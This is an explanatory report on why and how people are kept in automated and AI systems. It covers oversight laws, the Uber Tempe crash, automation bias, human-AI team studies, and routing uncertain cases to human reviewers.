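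Small groups with a lot to lose often have more influence than large groups with a little to gain, as the economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965. A driver who could lose a livelihood has more reason to attend a council hearing than a passenger who might save $3 on a ride. Companies that stand to gain billions also have good reason to take part. Of the 32 organisations that the Senate Judiciary Committee listed as opponents of SB 1246, all but the United Spinal Association are companies or appear to represent business interests. Of the 13 supporters, eight represent workers and five are consumer or safety groups.

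Governors and mayors have often vetoed requirements for a person in autonomous vehicles after legislators passed them. Newsom vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a person in heavy autonomous trucks, and the autonomous vehicle bill he signed in 2026 did not require a person in the car. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, vetoed a similar truck bill, and Frey vetoed a requirement for autonomous taxis in Minneapolis. Governors and mayors may give more weight to passengers and investment because the whole state or city elects them, though these three may just have liked the technology.

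### Two pilots on every flight

Pilots have the advantage of defending an existing rule. Their campaign, Safety Starts With 2, does not need a legislature to pass anything, only regulators to keep refusing to let one pilot fly alone. The US pilots' union ALPA and an international federation of pilots' associations lead the campaign. When the ITF joined, it brought in cabin crew, ground staff, air traffic controllers and engineers.

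ITF's *Safety Starts With 2* gives a reason for the wider alliance: "Today the cockpit, tomorrow the cabin, the ramp, the tower." Cabin crew who help pilots now may expect help in return when an airline wants fewer cabin crew. The campaign also argues that first officers learn to be captains by sitting beside captains. An airline that removed the second pilot would need another way to provide that experience, and any estimate of the savings should include the cost.

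The campaign material also states that travellers "overwhelmingly want two pilots at the controls", but gives no figure. The surveys described earlier were about aircraft with no pilot, which is a much bigger change than letting one of two pilots sleep during the cruise. Passengers may well dislike both, but those surveys don't measure their opinion of the smaller change.

The study for EASA raised the same concerns about illness and missed cross-checks as the unions did, so the unions' interest in jobs is not a reason to dismiss their safety argument. That evidence can justify the rule for now, but not the ITF resolution's opposition to every future cut in crews.

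### European rules on automated decisions

Some laws require human involvement across many industries. Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has restricted fully automated decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Automatic refusal of an online loan application is a standard example.

An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises the automation must include suitable safeguards.

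Under guidance from European data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant information. An employee who routinely applies the computer's answer does not count as a reviewer. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. A company therefore cannot always avoid Article 22 by sending its score to a person at another firm.

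Article 22 can require human review of only a small share of decisions. Suppose a lender handles 100,000 applications a year under the contract exception and rejects 20,000 of them. If 5 percent of the rejected applicants ask for a review, staff must reconsider 1,000 decisions, or 1 percent of the total. The rest remain fully automated.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and border control. Whereas Article 22 protects the individual whom a decision affects, Article 14 tells developers how to design the system. They must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate to the system, the people overseeing it must be able to:

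- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it is working abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

The organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They do not have to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule has exceptions for policing and border control.

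Article 14 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone that date to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. On that timetable, the article does not yet bind anyone. Even then, it will not apply directly to cars and airliners, because separate EU laws govern their safety.

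The United States has no federal equivalent, but California has adopted a narrower rule. *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (Maxwell, 2026) describes it as the first ban in the country on firing decisions made by AI alone. The state announced it with other worker protections in *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). A manager who has to make such decisions may still only sign them, and the same doubt applies to the European rules.

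### Liability without a staffing rule

A firm may keep a person even where no law requires it, because it expects to lose more in court otherwise. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the firm took reasonable care, and common practice in the trade is often important evidence. If every other clinic has a doctor check the software's reading of a scan, a clinic that does not will have to explain why.

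Suppose a clinic reads 20,000 scans a year and pays a doctor $8 to check each one, or $160,000 a year. The doctor catches nothing that the software misses, so ten serious cancers go unnoticed each year either way. If the doctor checked the scans, only one in ten of these patients wins a claim, because the clinic followed normal practice. If the software worked alone, two in ten win. At $400,000 per successful claim, the clinic expects to pay $400,000 a year with the doctor and $800,000 without. After the doctor's pay, keeping the doctor saves the clinic $240,000 a year.

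Insurers can have the same effect by charging more for a system that runs alone, or by refusing to cover it. Some require a second pilot in business jets that one pilot can legally fly.

A person can also draw blame away from the company. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Carmakers have a similar reason to sell systems that the driver must supervise, because the driver then remains responsible for much of what happens. But carmakers can still be held liable. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

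A firm's incentive to keep a person in the system depends on the liability rule. Under a new EU directive on defective products, which national laws must follow from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and its maker can owe compensation for a defect that injures someone even if nobody was careless. The maker then gains little by showing that it followed normal practice and had a person watching. Keeping the person benefits the maker only if that person prevents injuries or takes on some of the legal responsibility.

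Normal practice can also change. Once most clinics let software read scans alone and get good results, a clinic may have to explain why its doctor overruled a correct reading.

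## What the person who is kept adds, and where this fails

Laws, unions and insurers can keep a person in an automated system, but they can't guarantee that the person makes it safer. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge expected people to remain in automated systems because of the cost of full automation and public refusal of it. Writing mainly about process industries such as chemicals, she argued that automation can make the jobs of those who remain harder.

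### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument starts with designers who think operators are unreliable and automate as much as they can. They automate the parts they understand, which tend to be the easy ones. The operator keeps "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody knew how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over if it fails.

Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without practice. Experienced operators change a plant's output with a few well-timed adjustments, and it moves smoothly to the new level. Novices overcorrect, so the output swings above and below the target. After years of only watching, an experienced operator may control the plant like a novice. The machine is also most likely to hand over control when something has gone wrong, which is when the operator needs more skill than usual.

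Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. In manually controlled plants, they came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over within seconds must act on much less information.

Bainbridge thought watching was close to impossible, even though it looks like the simpler duty. People can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators write down the readings helps little, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean. Even an attentive operator can't check each decision of a computer that works faster and weighs more factors than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, although the firm may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

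Bainbridge's last irony is that the best automated systems may need the most spending on training, because operators get less practice as the machine becomes more reliable. A firm that automates most of a job and keeps someone for emergencies should count that training as a running cost. Bainbridge also warned that the first automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

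Doctors may be losing skills in the same way. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in the patients or the workload could account for some of the drop.

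The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 also fits the argument, though several things went wrong at once. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, which made the autopilot disconnect. One pilot pulled the nose up and the wings lost lift. Lowering the nose was the remedy, and a basic principle of flying, but the aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Two of the three pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbus aircraft. The cockpit's design made things worse. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls, and the stall warning stopped when the nose was at its highest and came back whenever a pilot lowered it.

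### Attention, trust and reaction time

Bainbridge took the half-hour limit from experiments Norman Mackworth ran in Britain in the 1940s. Participants watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and had to report when it occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 percent in the second, and did slightly worse after that. "Impossible" is therefore too strong, since people still noticed almost three-quarters of the double jumps. But these came every few minutes, whereas an operator may wait months for a dangerous failure.

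Reliable machines make people worse at noticing failures. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do several tasks in a flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engines. When the system's reliability was constant, people noticed about a third of its failures. When it alternated between high and low, they noticed about four-fifths. People whose only task was watching the engines noticed nearly all the failures. These results suggest that people who trust a machine turn their attention elsewhere, and that having other duties makes them miss many more failures.

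Automation bias can affect people even when they are looking directly at the evidence. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists chose the correct category 80 percent of the time and the most experienced 82 percent. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20 and 46 percent. The researchers planted the errors, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real software makes them.

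People who have noticed a problem still need time to act. In a driving simulator, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to take back control of a car travelling at 70 miles per hour, with no emergency and no time limit. The median time was 4.6 seconds for people who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. A car at that speed covers about 190 metres in 6.1 seconds. The slowest person took almost 26 seconds. People react faster in an emergency, but they have less time to understand what is happening.

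### The death of Elaine Herzberg

All these weaknesses mattered when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour, and the operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and intervene if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reconstructed the last six seconds before impact in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

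| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", never expecting her to enter the car's path | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle travelling along the road | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in the way and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
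| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back from braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Its sensors had detected her in time, but whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Operators said they encountered such pedestrians routinely, and the company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

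The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car had warned the operator that it was handing back control, and she had taken over within three seconds. Uber's design depended on her noticing the danger without a warning, and this time the alarm came a fifth of a second before impact.

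#### What Uber had removed

The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system. Uber switched that system off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but an independent British test on a closed course also found that the system would avoid the pedestrian or greatly reduce the car's speed.

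In an emergency, Uber's software delayed hard braking for one second in case the danger was a false alarm. If a crash then looked unavoidable, it would not brake hard just to soften the impact. The company relied on the operator to handle these cases.

About five months before the crash, Uber also stopped putting a second employee in each car. That employee had recorded unusual events on a laptop, which the operator could now do on a simpler tablet. This let Uber run more cars, but it removed someone who might have seen Herzberg or told the operator to put the phone away. Like pilots who check each other's work, the second employee had provided a safeguard that was not part of the official task.

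Each car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In the eleven months to February 2018, they used the videos to identify 18 operators who broke the rule against using phones. Uber therefore had evidence that its main safeguard was unreliable. After the crash, it put a second employee back in each car, monitored operators' attention as they drove and left Volvo's automatic braking switched on.

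### Who takes the blame

The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and that Uber's weak oversight and poor assessment of risk contributed. It called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

Prosecutors, by contrast, pursued only the operator. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that they first charged her with negligent homicide, a more serious offence than the endangerment she admitted. One prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyers said she had been looking at work messages on a second phone while the show played on the passenger seat. They also argued that a crash was bound to happen eventually without a second employee in the car.

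Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in an automated system who is blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is one of Elish's main examples. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and the instrument the operators relied on misled them into thinking there was too much water. They shut off the pumps that would have cooled the core, and more than a third of it melted. A presidential commission criticized the control room and the management, but wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor. Early headlines blamed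 human error.

The Tempe operator fits this description only in part. She could have stopped the car, and she chose to watch television. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, removed the safeguards that would have made up for her inattention, and seldom checked on her. Her responsibility for looking away doesn't reduce the company's responsibility for relying on her alone.

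Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way to see the fault, and that investigators had already studied it for months before the public heard about it. An operator is more likely to be blamed when an accident makes the news immediately and someone was at the controls.

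### Whether people and AI do better together

Accidents can show how oversight fails but not how often it helps. Experiments that measure people alone, AI alone and the two together are better suited to that question. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 comparisons. They expressed each one as:

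*g = (average score together − average score of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation*

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. A positive g means the combination did better, and a g of about 0.2 counts as small.

| Combination compared with | Tasks included | g |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | +0.64 |
| The better of people or AI alone | All | −0.23 |
| The better of people or AI alone | People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
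| The better of people or AI alone | The AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The better of people or AI alone | Choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The better of people or AI alone | Creating content | +0.19 |

AI usually helped people, but people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The gain in creating content could be due to chance, but the difference in results between creating content and choosing between options probably isn't.

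In one set of experiments, people were right 55 percent of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. When identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it often overrule the AI when it is right.

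We can work out how good a reviewer has to be. Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. The reviewer raises accuracy only if:

*e × c > (1 − e) × s*

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the machine's errors and spoils 2 percent of its right answers. If the machine is wrong 27 percent of the time, the reviewer raises accuracy by about 12 percentage points. If the machine is wrong 2 percent of the time, the same reviewer lowers accuracy by about one point, because there are few errors to correct and many right answers to spoil. A helpful reviewer can therefore become harmful as the machine improves, even if the reviewer's skill stays the same. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, so a reviewer who mostly catches deadly ones could still be worth keeping.

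#### Newer models

The 2024 analysis covers mostly older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI, and by late October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People working with AI still did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). In an experiment by Goh and colleagues (2024), for instance, doctors scored 74 percent on difficult diagnostic cases without GPT-4 and 76 percent with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

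Teams of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task than when both worked on the same part. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that divided the work this way, too few to draw a conclusion. The newer result is still only a correlation, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons include a score for the AI alone, so the negative result comes from a small part of the evidence. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. But the researchers found the same pattern with a different method and almost entirely different studies, which makes a large mistake less likely. Peer review takes time, so many of these experiments must have used weaker models than those available in late 2026. As models make fewer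 errors, reviewers will find it harder to improve on them, unless the reviewers also get better at recognising the errors that remain.

These experiments measure average performance on tasks with frequent, known answers. A pilot or reactor operator is there mainly for events that may happen once in a career, and an experiment with a few dozen ordinary cases provides almost no evidence about those.

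#### Radiologists who underused the AI

Even when people know something that the AI does not, they may fail to combine their knowledge with the AI's. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists diagnose chest X-rays. The radiologists saw some images with no other information and others with the AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared each answer with the combined judgement of five experienced specialists.

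The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, yet on average its estimates did not improve their diagnoses. The estimates helped when the AI's predictions were confident and hurt when they were uncertain. The radiologists did have something to contribute, because the clinical history improved their diagnoses and the AI had no access to it.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated its estimate as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same image. Suppose a patient has a 10 percent chance of a disease, and a shadow on the X-ray raises it to 50 percent. If the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow, the chance is still 50 percent, but a radiologist who counts the shadow twice will put it at 90 percent.

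Because of these mistakes, the researchers calculate that most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. They revised the paper in August 2026, but the AI dates from 2019. A better model would probably strengthen the case for giving it more images, but the radiologists' double counting does not depend on the model's quality.

Radiologists and AI can work well together when each has a separate role. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported on a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of about 106,000 women. For half of them, AI estimated the risk and sent most mammograms to one radiologist instead of the usual two. Radiologists in that group found 29 percent more cancers and did 44 percent less reading than those in the group screened the usual way. The combination improved on existing practice, but the trial had no group screened by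 AI alone, so we can't tell how much the radiologists added.

### Whether oversight rules protect anyone

Governments often require human oversight when they use an algorithm to make decisions about people. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on such oversight. Some restrict only decisions that a machine makes alone, some stress that officials are free to overrule the machine, and the strictest require "meaningful" human involvement.

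Green's first objection is that most research finds people cannot reliably do what these rules require of them. This leads to the second objection, that a rule requiring a safeguard that does not work can make a flawed algorithm look acceptable. An agency can buy a tool it could not defend as the sole decision-maker and point to the official who signs each decision. The vendor can say its tool only gives advice. When a decision is wrong, the official takes the blame, as in Elish's examples.

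Green would make agencies justify the algorithm itself before using it. They would have to explain in writing why it suits the decision, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval. They should not use an algorithm that violates basic rights or is untrustworthy, even with a person overseeing it.

Defenders of oversight can reply that poor results under bad conditions are a reason to improve the conditions. Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that overseers are effective if they have the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the situation, control over their own behaviour and the right intentions. The Tempe operator could brake and had a clear view of the road, but she wasn't paying attention. The EU's AI Act has similar requirements for overseers. Meeting such conditions makes oversight more expensive, though, and the mammogram experiment suggests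 that even expertise only partly prevents poor oversight.

Another reply is that if the law would never let the algorithm decide alone, officials using it should be compared with officials working without it. In both of Vaccaro and colleagues' analyses, people did better with AI than without. This is a good reason to give officials a sound tool, but it doesn't show that their oversight makes a bad tool safe.

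An official can also do things that no prior review can, such as hearing a claimant whose circumstances the designers never considered. Green accepts that individual justice requires human judgement in some decisions, and would keep oversight where there is evidence that it works. The disagreement is mostly about who must prove that it works. Many current rules are based on the assumption that a person is a safeguard, whereas Green wants agencies to prove this first, as airlines must prove that a smaller crew is safe.

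### The accidents that did not happen

People have also prevented disasters that machines were about to cause. In October 2008 the flight computers of a Qantas airliner misread faulty sensor data and twice pushed the nose down over the Indian Ocean. The dives injured more than 100 people, but the pilots regained control and landed with no deaths. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system showed five American missiles approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported the warning as a false alarm. He was right, though his superiors might also have doubted the warning if he had passed it on.

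The public did not hear about Petrov until the 1990s, and most successes never become public. Investigators study accidents, so they do not see the cases where an operator brakes in time. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 dangerous errors and its operators catch 950. Investigators will see only the 50 crashes, each involving an operator who failed. Judged by those crashes alone, the operators would look useless, although they prevented 95 percent of the crashes that could have happened.

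An operator's success can look like a failure in crash records. Before Herzberg's death, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In one, an oncoming vehicle was in the test car's lane, and the operator took control, swerved and hit a parked car. The operator may have prevented a head-on collision, but the NTSB lists the event as one of only two in which the test car struck something.

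People also prevent harm in ways that look like ordinary work, such as noticing that an instruction doesn't fit the case or allowing for a machine's known quirks. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers usually treat this variation in how people work as a fault to control, even though training, procedures and automation would seldom succeed without it. This flexibility also led the operators at Three Mile Island to shut off the pumps, so its value depends on how well people understand the system.

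Counting every intervention would overstate what people add, since operators sometimes take over when they don't need to. In 2020, Waymo addressed this by simulating what its cars would have done if the operator had not stepped in. Over 6.1 million miles in Arizona, nearly all with a trained operator at the wheel, the cars had 18 collisions or lighter contacts. The simulations showed 29 more that would have happened without the operators, most of them minor. By Waymo's estimate, its operators had therefore prevented about 60 percent of the contacts that would otherwise have occurred. An office or hospital could make a similar estimate only if it recorded both the machine's original suggestions and the final decisions, and later found out which were right.

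## Designing the division of work around the reason for keeping people

Waymo had test operators in its cars because nobody yet knew how safe the software was, and they prevented crashes partly because their job suited that reason. Judges, radiologists and insurance clerks who work beside machines are there for other reasons, and giving them the same job as the operators would not serve any of those reasons.

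Organisations often automate whatever they can and leave the rest to a person, as Bainbridge complained in 1983. It is better to ask why the person is there, then work out what they must do, what they must know and what they must be free to change.

| Reason for keeping a person | Person's task | Information, time and authority needed | Measure of success | When the role could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
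| Cost | Decide the cases in which the machine is least reliable | The whole case, not just the machine's answer; as long as such a case normally takes; power to decide it | Total cost of labour and errors, including errors in cases the machine decided | When automating those cases costs less than paying people to handle them |
| Unproven safety | Catch failures that testing has not ruled out | A live view of what the machine is doing; enough warning to understand a problem; power to stop the machine without asking anyone | Share of staged failures caught in time; harm that real interventions prevent, minus harm they cause | When evidence shows that the machine alone is at least as safe |
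| Distrust | Adjust or stop the machine, or help a worried user | An honest account of what the control does; access to it whenever the user wants it; a real effect within safe limits | How many people use the system, and how well it performs with the control | When people are just as willing to use the system without the control |
| Principle | Make the decision and answer for it | The full file and a hearing for the person affected; time to consider the case afresh; power to decide either way | Whether people get a hearing, reasons and a correction if the decision is wrong | When the public changes its mind about the principle; a better machine is not enough |
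| Legal duty | Serve the purpose of the law, usually review or supervision | Everything relevant to the case, and training; time for a real review; power to overturn the result | Share of planted errors corrected, as well as compliance | When lawmakers change the rule or grant an exemption |

A role designed around one reason for keeping people can be useless for another. The cheapest arrangement sends a person only the doubtful cases, but then no person hears from a claimant whose claim the software rejects with high confidence. Letting users change a forecast by two points may persuade them to accept a dangerous system without making it any safer. An employer who keeps one person for several reasons must provide the information, time and authority that each reason requires, and cannot end the role while any of those reasons still applies.

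Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, instead divide work by the task's risk and complexity. They would let AI handle simple, low-risk tasks alone, have it assist people with harder ones, and use it to criticise people's decisions when risk and complexity are both high. Risk helps decide how thoroughly to test a system, but it doesn't determine what the person should do. Flying an airliner and sentencing a defendant are both high-risk, but a pilot must be quick while a judge must listen. Afroogh and colleagues partly account for such differences by also considering people's preferences, such as parents wanting to read a bedtime story themselves.

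### Sending uncertain cases to people

When a firm keeps people because full automation would cost too much, it should give them the work where they save the most money. The partial-automation cost model described earlier uses one level of accuracy for the whole task, but a machine is usually more reliable on some cases than on others. Many systems attach a confidence score to each answer, so the firm can accept answers that score above a chosen threshold and send the other cases to people.

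Sending a case to a person is worthwhile if:

*(machine's error rate − person's error rate) × cost of an error > cost of the person's time*

We can rearrange this to find the threshold:

*machine's error rate > person's error rate + (cost of the person's time ÷ cost of an error)*

Suppose an insurer handles 100,000 claims a year. A clerk costs $4 per claim and gets 2 percent of claims wrong. The claims fall into four groups according to the software's confidence. Suppose also, for now, that its confidence figures are accurate, so it gets 3 percent of claims wrong when its confidence is 97 percent.

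| Software's confidence | Claims | Errors if the software decides | Errors if clerks decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 60,000 | 300 | 1,200 |
| 97% | 20,000 | 600 | 400 |
| 90% | 12,000 | 1,200 | 240 |
| 70% | 8,000 | 2,400 | 160 |

If an error costs $40, a clerk's time costs a tenth as much. Clerks should therefore take claims on which the software's error rate is above 12 percent, or its confidence is below 88 percent. The next table gives the yearly cost of labour and errors for different thresholds, excluding the cost of the software.

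| Claims that go to clerks | Total if an error costs $40 | Total if an error costs $100 | Total if an error costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $180,000 | $450,000 | $4,500,000 |
| Confidence below 88% | $122,400 | $258,000 | $2,292,000 |
| Confidence below 94% | $132,000 | $210,000 | $1,380,000 |
| Confidence below 97.6% | $204,000 | $270,000 | $1,260,000 |
| All | $480,000 | $600,000 | $2,400,000 |

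As errors become more costly, the best threshold rises from 88 to 94 to 97.6 percent, and the clerks' share of claims rises from 8 to 20 to 40 percent. The threshold never passes 98 percent, because the software makes fewer mistakes than the clerks when its confidence is above that level. Giving clerks the most confident group too would add 900 errors a year, so it would be a bad choice however much an error cost.

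The example assumes that clerks are as accurate on hard claims as on easy ones, which is unlikely. Suppose they get 25 percent of the hardest group wrong, compared with the software's 30 percent. They prevent five errors per hundred claims. At $40 an error, that saves $2 a claim, but the clerks cost $4 a claim. The firm should let the software decide those claims too, or improve the clerks' training. It can only learn how accurate the clerks are by testing them on the kind of claim they will receive.

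### When the confidence figures are wrong

The method works only if the software is well calibrated, meaning that it is right on about 97 percent of the claims where its confidence is 97 percent. Suppose it is right on only 85 percent of the 20,000 claims in that group. With errors at $100 each and the threshold at 94 percent, the insurer still accepts these answers, and 3,000 of them are wrong. Those errors cost $300,000, while clerks could have handled the same claims for $120,000, including the cost of their own errors.

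The insurer may not notice, because nobody looks at the claims that the software decides confidently. The insurer should therefore send clerks a random sample of these claims. In a sample of 200, well-calibrated software would make about 6 errors and the overconfident version about 30, so $800 of clerks' time would be enough to reveal the problem. If the software still ranks claims correctly, the insurer can keep using it and choose a threshold based on the measured error rates.

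Ranking claims by how likely they are to be wrong matters as much as calibration. Software that gave every claim in the example a confidence of 95.5 percent, its average accuracy, would be perfectly calibrated but would not help choose which claims to send to clerks. General-purpose AI models can have a similar weakness because, as Kelly and colleagues found, they often express no doubt when they are wrong.

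### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish breast-screening trial mentioned earlier, MASAI, used this kind of routing in ordinary medical practice. Software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and the usual two read those scoring 10.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe several precautions in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read an examination alone. Examinations that the software failed to process went to two readers as usual. The radiologists saw the risk score, but first read the images without the software's marks, which were available only for scores of 8 and above. The researchers also flagged the riskiest 1 percent of examinations, using a cut-off based on scores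 in the local population. They told radiologists to call these women back for more tests unless the alarm was obviously false.

The trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported or standard screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the radiologists found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added two years of follow-up and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. The number of interval cancers in the table comes from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

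| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers but called back only seven more women who turned out not to have cancer. The trial does not show how much of the gain came from the routing, because the radiologists also had the risk scores, the marks and the instruction about the riskiest examinations.

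The follow-up results are good but less decisive. The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower in the AI group, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20 percent higher, so the method passed the test of being no worse, but the results do not establish that it prevents interval cancers.

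Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than standard screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Standard screening might have found some of the others in the next round. Some might have grown too slowly ever to cause harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. Longer follow-up could help to tell these cases apart. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI in screening.

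#### Why one radiologist still reads every scan

MASAI did not test removing the last radiologist, but we can roughly estimate the effect. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87 to 90 percent of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If that held in the trial, about 34 to 44 of the 338 cancers had lower scores. Radiologists would have found these by reading about 47,700 examinations with lower scores, or one cancer for every 1,100 to 1,400 readings, compared with one for every 420 in standard screening.

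A health service could reasonably pay for those readings, since each one takes little time and a missed cancer can kill. The case for them weakens as the software improves. In a Norwegian comparison, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a newer version of the software gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 percent for the older one. The share of interval cancers given the top score hardly changed, at 44.5 and 45.0 percent. A hospital that installs an update should therefore recheck what each score means before deciding whether to keep, move or drop a threshold.

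### Remote help for driverless cars

Driverless taxis also send uncertain cases to people, but they do so while blocking a street. A remote worker can view the car's camera feeds and answer a question from the software or suggest a way round an obstacle. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these workers do not watch the cars continuously, and the software can reject their advice.

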